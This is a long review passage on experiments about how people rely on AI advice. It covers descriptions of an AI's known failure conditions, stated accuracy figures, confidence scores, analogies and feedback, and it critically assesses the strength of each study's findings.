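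Cabrera and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in the weak groups of the review task to descriptions that were not actionable enough. The description was fully actionable in one sense, because a review that is not genuine must be fake. But acting on it meant trusting a percentage over one's own reading of the review, and people who are right only 55% of the time have little else to base a decision on. By contrast, a participant who read the warning about woodpeckers could look at the bird again and see the right answer. Descriptions may therefore work best where people can confirm the error themselves once they know to look for it.

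### Following the AI where there is no warning

Cabrera and colleagues did not expect descriptions to increase reliance on the other items. They suggest that an AI seems unreliable in general when its errors are unexplained, but dependable on other items when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. They cite research on trust in which an AI's unreliable behavior over time made people rely on it less.

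Participants may also have inferred more directly that, because some items carried a warning that the AI is often wrong, it could be trusted on the rest. That inference was sound in the experiment, where the AI was 95% accurate on items without a warning. It would be riskier in a real product, because developers know only some of a model's weaknesses, and the cases without a warning would include all the failures they had not yet found. A description that made people follow the AI more in those cases would also make them accept those errors more often. The experiment could not have shown this effect, because only one of the 20 answers without a warning was wrong.

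The average accuracy of people with descriptions rose by about 0.6 points per item in the review task (p = 0.020) and 0.3 points per item in the bird task (p = 0.035), or about 18 and 9 points over the 30 items. In the review task, people with and without descriptions started at about the same accuracy, and the gap opened only later. In the bird task, people with descriptions were ahead from the start.

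From this, Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions help people learn to work with an AI faster. This claim is stronger than their exploratory analysis supports. A significant improvement in one condition but not in another is not evidence that the two differ, and they report that both AI groups improved at a similar rate in the bird task. They also suggest that descriptions matter most at the beginning, before people have learned from experience. This is reasonable, but the review task doesn't fit it well.

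Some participants learned about the AI's weak spots without help. In both AI conditions, people commented that the AI failed on certain kinds of items. One person in the plain-AI bird condition worked out that the AI usually got the general type of bird right but the exact species wrong. That rule covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and it is arguably a better description than the two the experimenters wrote.

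### Ratings of the AI

After the last item, participants in the two AI conditions rated how helpful the AI was, how likely they were to use it again and how much they trusted it. Cabrera and colleagues had predicted higher ratings from people who saw descriptions, but they found no significant difference on any question in any task. Most people rated the AI favorably in both conditions.

These ratings give no sign that admitting to 20% accuracy on some cases put users off, although a small drop would be hard to detect with so few people. On the woodpeckers, the descriptions changed how people used the AI's answers, even though the ratings showed no clear change.

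### Sentences attached to the item

The experimenters made the descriptions unusually easy to use. Software identified each item that belonged to a weak group and displayed the description next to it, so participants didn't have to remember a failure condition or recognize a case that met it. People who read about weaknesses in a manual or a notice before use have to do both, and the experiment provides no evidence that they can.

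In the review task, the description also had little to do with what made the case difficult. The paper's sample wording, "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", does not mention exclamation marks. In effect, it was a low confidence score that a participant could use for the review in front of her, but she couldn't apply it to a new review unless she worked out what the marked reviews had in common.

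This makes it hard to tell how much the content of the descriptions mattered. If the same ten items had instead carried a plain note such as "check this one carefully", people might have looked at the woodpeckers again and corrected the AI just as often. The experiment had no such condition, so it cannot separate the effect of stating how and how often the AI fails from the effect of drawing attention to the right cases.

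The descriptions were also exactly true. Every participant who read that the AI was 20% accurate on a group of items then saw five items from that group, and the AI was right on exactly one. A developer's figure for a real subgroup is an estimate from a test set, and the AI's accuracy on the next few cases a user sees may be quite different. Real models also tend to make errors on blurred photographs and ambiguous texts that people find hard too. If the mock errors were assigned regardless of item difficulty, participants would have found them easier to correct than real ones.

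Cabrera and colleagues also note that their participants had little expertise in the tasks and nothing to lose from a mistake. A doctor might notice an AI's failures sooner and need the descriptions less, or might become more cautious after reading one because an error would have serious consequences. The researchers tested only one type of description, and only for classification, where an answer is simply right or wrong. For a system that writes text, a description would have to cover problems such as grammar or mistaken references.

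### Why not just fix the failures?

Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers may need to tell users about a model's known failures because repairing the model is often difficult. Developers can't correct a neural network by editing one rule. In interviews the paper cites, practitioners said that fixing one problem had made the model fail in unrelated ways, and some avoided updates for fear of causing new failures. Retraining can also require data that is expensive or hard to find, such as recordings of many different accents. The paper notes that researchers had known about some biases and basic logical errors in language models for years without being able to remove them.

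They therefore see descriptions as an intermediate measure, which lets people work with an imperfect model while its developers improve it.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that developers should retrain the model, but there are easier fixes. To show a description on the right items, the software must already recognize the cases where the AI usually fails, so it could hide the AI's answer on those cases instead. That would probably have worked as well as the description in the woodpecker group, because people with no AI were also more accurate than people with the plain AI. In the review task, the software could have reversed the AI's label in both weak groups and reached 26 out of 30 with no human help, well above what people with descriptions achieved.

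Descriptions have a clearer advantage when only the user can recognize the failure condition, for instance because it depends on visible information the software lacks. They may also be better than hiding the AI's answer when a wrong answer is still informative, for example because it narrows the choice to two species. The experiment tested neither advantage directly, because the software detected every weak case and no participants had the AI's answers hidden in those cases.

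### Later accounts of the results

Other authors have reported the findings more strongly than the data allow. The original paper's abstract states only that descriptions "can" increase accuracy. In a 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues write that descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance in all three domains. However, people corrected significantly more errors in only one of the six weak groups, and the study did not measure whether they verified anything.

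Vaccaro and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate a general pattern they found. When people are better than the AI at a task, the two together tend to outperform either alone, as they did in the bird task. When the AI is better, the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone, as it did in the review task. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

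The example supports this explanation less well than it seems. The participants who reached 90% on the birds apparently had descriptions telling them when to doubt the AI, so their success is not evidence that they could judge this unaided. People who had the AI but no descriptions judged it badly on the woodpeckers. Vaccaro and colleagues mention the satellite task but not its result, which is less favorable to their account. People were far better than the AI at that task, and combining the two brought no significant improvement.

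MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, a summary of the meta-analysis for managers, repeats the percentages but doesn't mention the behavior descriptions or that the AI was simulated. The 73% accuracy is 22 out of 30, the score that the experimenters gave the AI in every task, but a reader would naturally take it to be the measured accuracy of a real bird classifier and a real detector of fake reviews.

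Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, point out that Cabrera and colleagues made up both the AI models and the descriptions of their behavior. Cabrera and colleagues could give participants accurate descriptions because they had decided in advance where the AI would fail. With a real model, someone first has to find the failure conditions and describe them in terms users can understand.

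## Other experiments in which people were told when a system fails

Cabrera and colleagues' strongest evidence for behavior descriptions came from a test that used one group of birds, a simulated AI, and software that attached each description to the right photograph. Other researchers have told people when a system fails in settings ranging from air traffic control to exam questions, and some left people to notice for themselves when the failure condition applied. The information helped in some of these experiments but not in others, with the clearest gains where people were short of time or about as good at the task as the AI.

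### Air traffic control and battlefield software

Automation researchers studied this question long before chatbots. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had air traffic controllers search simulated traffic for aircraft on course to come too close to each other, with help from an automated tool. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Masalonis told one group beforehand that the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

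The informed controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, but the two groups performed equally well overall. The informed group reported more conflicts, both real and false. In signal detection terms, the information changed their response bias (their readiness to report a conflict) but apparently not their discrimination (their ability to tell real conflicts from false ones). That change may be useful when a missed conflict is far worse than a false alarm, but it isn't the selective doubt that telling people when a system fails is supposed to produce.

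The informed controllers trusted the tool less where it was weak, but said they were generally more likely to accept its judgments without question, which was usually the right thing to do. Trust and acceptance were related only among the controllers who had not received the information.

A military simulation gave a more favorable result. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 60 human operators each worked with two software agents to detect and respond to battlefield threats. Knowing about the agents' reliability significantly affected team performance and how operators corrected bad recommendations. Fan and colleagues conclude that even a minimal basis for judging when to trust the agents helps operators make better decisions about using them. Experienced operators also accepted significantly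 fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones, so experience may partly substitute for a written statement.

### Rerouting aircraft around storms

*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes a more detailed test for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The 16 participants worked at the agency's technical center but had no experience with tools for managing traffic flow. In each scenario, a storm closed the planned route of five flights, and participants had four minutes to choose new routes. Each flight had six alternatives, which scored up to 1,000 points depending on weather, congestion and delay. Looking up the details of any route took three seconds. While choosing routes, participants also had to watch a congestion display and sort incoming messages, which required 8 responses in a quiet scenario and 20 in a busy one.

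In eight of the ten scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. When it recommended one route in a reliable scenario, it picked the best route for four flights and the second-best for the fifth. In an unreliable scenario, its single recommendation was always the second- or third-best route. Someone who followed it blindly would therefore lose points without ending up on a terrible route.

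Algorithm X was reliable for eastbound flights and Algorithm Y for westbound ones, and all participants saw the flights' direction and the algorithm's name on the screen before a scenario began. Half of the participants also read an explanation on three extra slides. It stated that United Airlines dispatchers and controllers along the eastbound route had helped develop Algorithm X, which therefore "does better" at choosing routes there, and that JetBlue dispatchers and westbound controllers had done the same for Algorithm Y. These participants also kept a summary card. The others saw the same labels without the explanation. Woroch and colleagues used words instead of percentages because some people in an earlier experiment who were told that an aid was 80% reliable had agreed with it about 80% of the time.

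The two groups did equally well in the scenarios without a tool. With the tool, the informed group scored higher in busy scenarios (p = 0.010) but not in quiet ones (p = 0.703), and its lead across busy and quiet scenarios combined was not significant (p = 0.089). According to the researchers, people in quiet scenarios had time to examine the alternatives and didn't need to know when the tool was good, while informed participants in busy scenarios knew when they could skip the search. Looking up the five other routes for all five flights would take at least 75 of the 240 seconds.

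The evidence on reliance comes from participants' ratings, after each flight, of how far they had relied on the recommendation. The informed group gave clearly higher ratings in reliable scenarios than in unreliable ones, while the other group's ratings were about the same in both. Woroch and colleagues don't report how often either group took a recommended route or looked up others. The informed group may have looked up fewer routes, since it rated the physical demand of the task, which included key presses, at 2.8 out of 10, against 5.6 for the other group. With eight people in each group, though, that could also be a difference in how they used the scale. The information made no clear difference to how quickly people responded to the congestion display or the messages.

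The uninformed group could have learned the pattern from feedback, since all participants saw each route's score and the tool's recommendations after every scenario. But the pattern combined two features, neither of which was informative alone, and eight scenarios were apparently too few to work it out. Players in the assembly-line game also had more trouble with complicated failure conditions. A written explanation may be most valuable for conditions like these, which are easy to apply once known but hard to discover.

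### More reliance on the system as a whole

By the end, the informed group rated the rerouting tool's performance at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and said they were more likely to use its suggestions (6.6 against 4.8). Their trust ratings were also higher, but not significantly.

Masalonis found something similar among the controllers, and Cabrera and colleagues suspected the same from their averages. All three experiments suggest that telling people where a system fails can make them rely on it more overall. None of them shows this directly from people's behavior, because two used self-reports and the third inferred reliance from accuracy. The slides in the rerouting experiment might also have improved people's opinion of the tool by mentioning that airline dispatchers and controllers had helped build it.

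Extra reliance made sense in all three cases, but it might not if the list of weak spots were incomplete.

### A landing computer that failed in certain weather

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) varied whether people could see the feature that marked an AI's failures, but never told anyone what it was. Participants recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars. They studied six charts of a proposed trajectory, chose to execute or abort the landing, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer" and then made a final decision. In one version of the experiment, with 90 participants, the computer was right in 60% of the scenarios and failed under specific weather conditions.

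Some participants saw only the trajectory charts. Others first saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere, and some of them also had to answer questions about it. People who had this information were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with the computer when it was wrong (p < 0.001). Their agreement with wrong advice fell toward 40%, while agreement with correct advice tended to rise. Ratings of trust in the computer's capabilities did not differ significantly, so behavior again changed without a clear change in attitude. The information also made the task more demanding.

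Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that people had formed a better mental model of the computer's limits. A simpler possible explanation is that seeing the weather helped people make better landing decisions themselves, so they disagreed with wrong advice more often even if they never noticed when the computer tended to fail. The computer also gave these participants an assessment of the conditions that was always correct, even when its landing advice was wrong, which may have helped some of them spot a contradiction.

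The experiment therefore supports giving people the facts they need to judge a case, but it is only indirect evidence about telling people when a system fails. Even with the facts, people followed wrong advice in a substantial share of cases. A sentence naming the weather in which the computer failed might have reduced that share, but no group received one.

### Rules written by a language model

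Mozannar and colleagues used real AI models, so they had to find the failure conditions first. Their software searched for groups of similar cases on which people tended to follow the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should. A language model, GPT-3.5, then described each group in words, producing rules such as "ignore AI when it's a highway during the night".

They tested the rules on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an object detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. The questions came from 14 subjects, some chosen because GPT-3.5 was especially good or bad at them.

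Some participants learned the rules through lessons, ten for the photographs and seven for the exam questions. In each lesson, they first answered an example with the AI's help and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the larger group the example belonged to, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI for that group, and how accurate people and the AI each were on it. They could also browse other examples from the group. At the end, they repeated the lessons whose example they had got wrong.

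Other participants had no lessons but saw the recommendation and description next to the AI's answer whenever a case belonged to one of the groups. Participants who had taken the lessons did part of the test with these messages and part without them.

| | Traffic lights: right | Time per image | Exam questions: right | Time per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | | 72.9% | |
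| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 s | 52.8% | 30.6 s |
| People with the AI, no rules | 77.2% | 7.8 s | 75.0% | 23.6 s |
| Rules taught beforehand | 82.6% | 5.9 s | 74.4% | 21.0 s |
| Rules shown on each case | 81.4% | 8.7 s | 69.8% | 29.5 s |
| Rules taught and shown | 79.9% | 7.6 s | 73.7% | 22.9 s |
| Practice with feedback, no rules | 80.4% | 6.8 s | Not tested | |

On the traffic lights, people who took the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than those who had the AI without rules, and this was the only significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They were also quicker. On the exam questions, no version of the rules improved accuracy. Showing the rules without lessons lowered accuracy by about 5 points and added 6 seconds per question. Mozannar and colleagues call this drop "weakly significant", but its corrected p-value was 0.101.

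Everyone in these comparisons had already read a card that gave the overall accuracy of people and of the AI, and listed kinds of cases on which the AI did unusually well or badly, so even the group without rules knew something about the AI's weak spots. The experiment measures what lessons or on-screen messages add to such a card. A comparison with people who knew nothing about the AI might have shown a larger effect.

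### Teaching beforehand or showing on each case

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that lessons are sufficient and that on-screen recommendations, in their current form, are not effective. The exam questions support their doubts about the recommendations, but the traffic-light results don't show whether lessons or on-screen rules work better. People who only saw the rules on the screen were 4.2 points more accurate than people without rules and 1.2 points less accurate than people who had taken the lessons. The standard error of that 1.2-point difference is about 2.2 points.

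Combining the two methods was no better than the lessons alone. People who took the lessons and also saw the messages were 2.7 points less accurate on the traffic lights and 0.7 points less accurate on the exam questions than people who only took the lessons, though the paper reports no statistical test of either difference. On the traffic lights, people given both pressed a button labeled "Use AI Answer" on 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% after the lessons alone and 21.4% with the messages alone. The researchers don't comment on this jump. The button is an imperfect measure of reliance because people could also follow the AI by entering the same answer themselves. If the 66.5% figure is right, people given both used the AI's answer far more often without becoming more accurate.

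The messages may have done harm on the exam questions because people working alone were right only 53% of the time, so they had no good alternative to the AI. People who saw the messages without lessons used the button less often than people without rules (on 34% of questions, compared with 40%) and spent longer on each question, perhaps because they were trying to work out more of the answers themselves. This explanation is a guess, since the paper doesn't report how they did on the questions with an "ignore" message.

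It is also unclear how much the wording of the rules contributed to the gain on traffic lights. One description was "various scenes of city streets and highways with typical traffic conditions", which fits a large share of all road photographs, and most of the other nine were nearly as broad. In the researchers' simulation, following ten rules exactly would have raised a person's accuracy on such images from 80% to about 82%. Participants who had read the rules once did just as well, though they are unlikely to have remembered ten overlapping descriptions and applied them perfectly.

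Much of the lessons' benefit may have come from their examples and feedback. One group practiced on examples and learned whether they and the AI had been right, but never read a rule. This group was 3.2 points more accurate than people without any lessons, though the difference was not significant. The full lessons beat practice alone by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the rules may have added little. Mozannar and colleagues nevertheless infer that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the success of the full lessons. The practice group's examples also came from a different method of grouping cases, so the two groups differed in more than whether they read the rules.

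### Why the results differ

Woroch and colleagues and Mozannar and colleagues give enough detail to compare their three tasks on the points most likely to matter:

| | Aircraft rerouting | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could users recognize the condition? | Yes, from two labels on the screen | Often not, because the descriptions were broad | Usually, from the subject of the question |
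| Did they have a better answer available? | Yes, if they had time to look for it | Sometimes, since people and the AI were about equally accurate | Less often, since the AI was far more accurate |
| When did they see the text? | Beforehand, with a card to keep | Beforehand, on each case, or both | Beforehand, on each case, or both |
| Did they get feedback? | After every scenario | During the lessons | During the lessons |
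| Did the text help? | In busy scenarios | After lessons | No |

**Recognizing the condition.** None of these experiments compared a condition that users could recognize with one that they couldn't. Contrary to expectation, the exam rules, which mostly named plain subjects such as marketing or US politics, didn't help, while the vague traffic-light rules came with a gain. Clear conditions may still be useful. The card may already have told people which subjects GPT-3.5 was bad at, and knowing the subject is of little help to someone who can't answer the question.

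Mozannar and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people studied examples and then wrote their own descriptions of where an AI did well or badly. Their performance on questions about a text rose by 5%, but the AI was simulated. People can presumably recognize a situation they have described in their own words, but the comparison doesn't show whether the writing or the examples helped.

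**Having a better answer.** Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the exam rules failed because the AI was so much more accurate than people and its explanations were convincing. This fits Cabrera and colleagues' results, where descriptions helped people correct the AI on the woodpeckers but not on the fake reviews. The explanation remains a conjecture because the exam and traffic-light tasks differ in many other ways.

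The rerouting experiment came closer to testing this directly, since the researchers varied how much time people had to find a better route. The information helped less when people had more time, because they could then find good routes without knowing when the tool was reliable. Together with the exam questions, this suggests that telling people when a system is reliable helps most when they could find a better answer with some effort but can't make that effort in every case.

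**Timing and feedback.** Only Mozannar and colleagues compared different ways of presenting the same rules, and their comparison was too imprecise to show which works better. The rerouting slides worked, which shows that people can use a condition they read about beforehand, at least when it is short and they can keep it on a card.

Judging by their own ratings, the uninformed participants in the rerouting experiment did not learn from feedback alone when to rely on the tool. The informed participants also got feedback, so they could confirm after each scenario that the slides were correct. Someone who reads a notice about an AI's weaknesses and then uses it at work may never find out which of its answers were wrong. Neither experiment tested whether people without such confirmation keep applying what they were told about when a system fails.

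## Accuracy figures and what people do with them

Developers can publish an overall accuracy figure without knowing when their model fails, because they only have to run it on a test set and count the right answers. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) points out that people deciding how far to trust a model often have little information besides this figure, their knowledge of the subject and a few encounters with the model. In experiments, people followed an AI more often when its stated accuracy was high, but learning how it had actually performed affected them more, and many users outside experiments never learn this.

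### What "90% accurate" refers to

Three different numbers can describe how often an AI is right:

- Stated accuracy is the figure that users read. It usually comes from held-out data, meaning examples that the developers kept out of training and used for testing.
- Observed accuracy is the share of right answers among the outputs that a user actually meets. Cabrera and colleagues' participants, for example, read 90% and met 73.3%.
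- Per-case confidence is the model's own estimate of the chance that one particular output is right. Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. Many models' raw scores are not.

A stated accuracy of 90% describes the test set. It applies to a user's own work only if her cases resemble the test cases, including in how many of them are hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program reads the dates on scanned documents:

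| | Share of the test set | Share of one archivist's documents | Program right | Archivist right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed | 90% | 30% | 95% | 75% |
| Handwritten | 10% | 70% | 45% | 75% |

On 1,000 test documents, the program reads 855 typed dates and 45 handwritten ones correctly, so "90% accurate" is true. On the archivist's documents, it is right only 60% of the time. If she believes the 90% figure and always accepts the program's reading, she gets 60 dates in 100 right, 15 fewer than she would get by reading them all herself. If she knew its accuracy on each kind of document, she could accept its readings of the typed ones, read the rest herself and get 81 right.

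A correct accuracy figure can also mislead when one answer is much rarer than the other. Suppose a tool catches 90% of fraudulent insurance claims and clears 90% of honest ones, which makes it 90% accurate on any mix of claims. In an office where 50 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, it flags 45 of those and 95 honest ones, so only about a third of its flags are right. Its clearances are right more than 99% of the time. An employee who assumes each flag is 90% likely to be right will accuse many honest customers. In the same office, a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate but would catch no fraud.

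### Stated and observed accuracy in the speed-dating experiments

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested how people respond to accuracy figures in three large experiments with online workers. Each participant predicted, in 40 cases, whether a person at a real speed-dating event had wanted to see their date again. For each case, participants read about the two people, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

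The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and others read no figure. All of them saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. The figures were true, because the researchers had trained four models that reached these accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters but made the same predictions on the 40 cases in the experiment.

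Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others. Those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who read no figure. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, and 3.6% of the variation in how often their final answers matched the model's.

After 20 cases, participants saw a screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. After that, the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching and 0.7% of the variation in agreement, though both effects remained statistically significant. Participants' ratings of their own trust followed the same pattern. Half the participants could earn a bonus of 10 cents per right answer, but this made no significant difference.

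Feedback also raised agreement with the model in every group, including those who had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95% and had just learned that it was only 80%. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 68 of the 1,994 participants.

Among participants who had read that the model was 60% accurate and had themselves scored between 60% and 80%, the rate of switching rose by 15 percentage points without the bonus and 11 points with it. They should have followed the model less if they had compared their own scores with the stated figure. This analysis was exploratory, and everyone in the experiment received feedback, so part of the increase could have come from getting used to the task. The screen also showed both scores together, so it is impossible to tell whether people needed to see their own.

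The other two experiments varied the observed accuracy. In the second, 757 participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate and then learned that it had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. When the observed accuracy was 100%, those who had read 90% still followed the model more than those who had read 60%. When it was 55%, the stated accuracy made no significant difference (p = 0.51 for both measures).

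In the third experiment, 1,042 participants read a stated accuracy of 50% or 90% and learned that the model had scored 55%, 80% or 100%. All then saw the same predictions for the remaining cases. The observed score strongly affected how often they switched, whichever figure they had read (p < 0.001). With the wider gap between 50% and 90%, the stated figure also had a detectable effect, even among people who had seen the model score 55%. Poor performance therefore weakened the stated figure's influence but did not always remove it.

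These experiments measured how much people relied on the model, but not whether they relied on it appropriately. In the first experiment, almost everyone would have benefited from relying on the model more, because it was better at the task than nearly all of them. The same high accuracy figure could harm an expert who is more accurate than the AI by leading them to rely on it too much. As with any statement about overall performance, users also can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

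### Adding a confidence score to each answer

Per-case confidence could in principle fill this gap, since it differs from one answer to the next. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 online workers the same speed-dating task with stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence scores. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy on the first 20 cases was 55% or 95%. Half of the participants saw only confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the others saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. After each case, participants estimated the chance that the model was right.

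The model's predictions in the second 20 cases were the same for everyone. The table shows how much a high value of each number, compared with a low one, changed people's responses in those cases. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Belief that the answer was right | Agreement with the model | Switching to the model's answer | Trust rating |
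| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people think the answers were more likely to be right, but did not make them follow the answers more often. Before the feedback, there were only weak signs of such an effect. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may change their answer only when their belief in the model's answer passes some threshold, so a moderate rise in belief might not change what they do. Participants may also have used the score as their answer when asked about their belief, since both were numbers between 0 and 1.

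A per-case confidence score is meant to help a user distinguish between a single model's answers. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who always saw high scores with people who always saw lower ones, and averages for whole groups can't show whether people used the scores this way. The results therefore don't show that confidence scores are useless. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people trusted a model more on the cases where its confidence was high.

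Many of the scores also didn't match the model's accuracy. Some participants saw scores of at least 0.8 on every answer from a model that was right on 11 of the first 20 cases. Others saw scores of at most 0.8 from a model that was right on 19 of 20. Ignoring the scores was reasonable once the feedback had revealed this. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note that little research has compared how well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores affect people's decisions.

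The accuracy people observed had the largest effect on their behavior, but it also misled some of them. Participants who had seen the model score 55% followed it less in the second half than those who had seen it score 95%. In that half, the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80%) for every participant, while people working alone were right on about 63%. The participants who had come to doubt the model were therefore rejecting advice that was usually better than their own judgment.

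Twenty cases are a small sample even when they are typical. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will make four or more errors in 20 answers about one time in eight, so a user who sees four errors has only weak evidence against a stated figure of 90%. Nine errors would be very strong evidence that the figure doesn't hold for her cases.

### Explaining the figure with an analogy

People might make poor use of an accuracy figure because they don't grasp what a percentage means in practice. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this idea with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and decided again, earning a bonus of 10 pence for each right answer. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third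 read that figure with an analogy. Each person in the third group read that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the AI or how much they said they trusted it. Their final accuracy was 54% with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with the figure and an analogy. The drop in the analogy group was statistically significant. He et al. suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong and made following it feel riskier. If so, the effect would resemble the harm a general warning can do, but measured reliance did not fall significantly, so the cause of the drop in accuracy remains unclear.

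The comparisons themselves caused some of the trouble. One participant had never taken a French train, another believed French trains were highly efficient, and a third thought weather forecasts were usually wrong. People who knew the subject of their analogy well rated it as more useful and felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it more appropriately. Skill with numbers made no significant difference either.

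In a repeat of the test with 248 people who each saw analogies from several subjects, He and colleagues again found no improvement in appropriate reliance. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) later studied analogies for non-expert users and found no measurable benefit, although participants' comments gave them some hope for better analogies.

The bare 75% figure may have been too low to have an effect. In the speed-dating experiment, figures of 60% and 70% changed little compared with no figure, and 75% is only slightly higher. He et al. tested only one figure, so they could not tell whether 90% would have influenced the loan decisions more. They could also have missed a small effect, because their sample was only large enough to detect a moderate one.

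The researchers offer another explanation, that people overestimated their own skill and so saw no reason to defer to a system that was right three times in four. In a pilot, 20 people working alone averaged 43% accuracy on the same ten applications. The AI was right on seven of the ten, so participants would have gained a lot by always following it. But the researchers did not measure how good people thought they were, and they leave the idea for future research. About half of the participants' mistakes also came from agreeing with the AI on the three applications it got wrong, and deferring to the AI more would not have prevented those mistakes.

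### Whether experience corrects a misleading figure

A misleading accuracy figure would do little lasting harm if people soon found out how good the AI really was. Participants in the speed-dating experiments adjusted only after the researchers gave them the model's score. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people have to judge for themselves how accurate the AI is.

In the experiment described earlier, students who saw the right answer after each conversation still often followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. In a later experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students would see the right answers. The assistant was either right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it argued against the student's correct answer, which students were on average 95% sure of. Some students talked with the assistant,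 while others only saw a one-line hint naming an answer.

| Share who followed the wrong advice in round five | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, right answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, right answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, right answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, right answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the right answers learned to discount the bad assistant. Among students who didn't see them, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. An earlier experiment without feedback gave the same result. On a final question that the students were unsure about, they adopted the assistant's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 89% if it had always been wrong.

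The students in that earlier experiment were partly aware of the errors. They rated the assistant that had been wrong as making more incorrect statements than the one that had been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Accurate feedback also had a drawback. In the first row of the table, two-thirds of the students who had seen the assistant succeed four times gave up a right answer they had been confident about on the assistant's advice.

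People may have learned so little on their own partly because Jones and colleagues had removed a clue people normally use. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) cites Lu and Yin's (2021) finding that when people have no information about an AI's performance, their reliance depends on how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. In the students' first four rounds, both assistants agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, so the students couldn't use the rate of agreement to tell the assistants apart. In ordinary use, agreement is informative for people who are good at the task, but it makes a bad system look reliable to people who share the AI's misconceptions.

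Four conversations are few, and over months of use people might notice contradictions or suffer the consequences of bad advice. But the students were trying to tell an assistant that was always right from one that was always wrong, and the difference between 90% and 80% accuracy is much harder to notice. Even a user who learned the right answer every time would need to check about 70 answers to have a three-in-four chance of detecting that an AI with a stated accuracy of 90% was right only 80% of the time.

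In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found that people respond to errors they can see, though not very strongly. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of them. They saw every result and then a summary, before bidding for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A participant could use the tool only if her bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, so her best strategy was to bid what she thought the chance was worth.

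Average bids were 27 cents after one error in ten attempts, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one error and five, that value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Participants had reasons to lower their bids less than the tool's record alone would justify, because they had seen only ten attempts, already had opinions about AI, and had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

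The average bid was 23 cents when the tool had failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents when it had failed on complex ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more. The averages don't show whether people learned the more useful lesson, which would be to bid less on the kind of diagram the tool had failed on.

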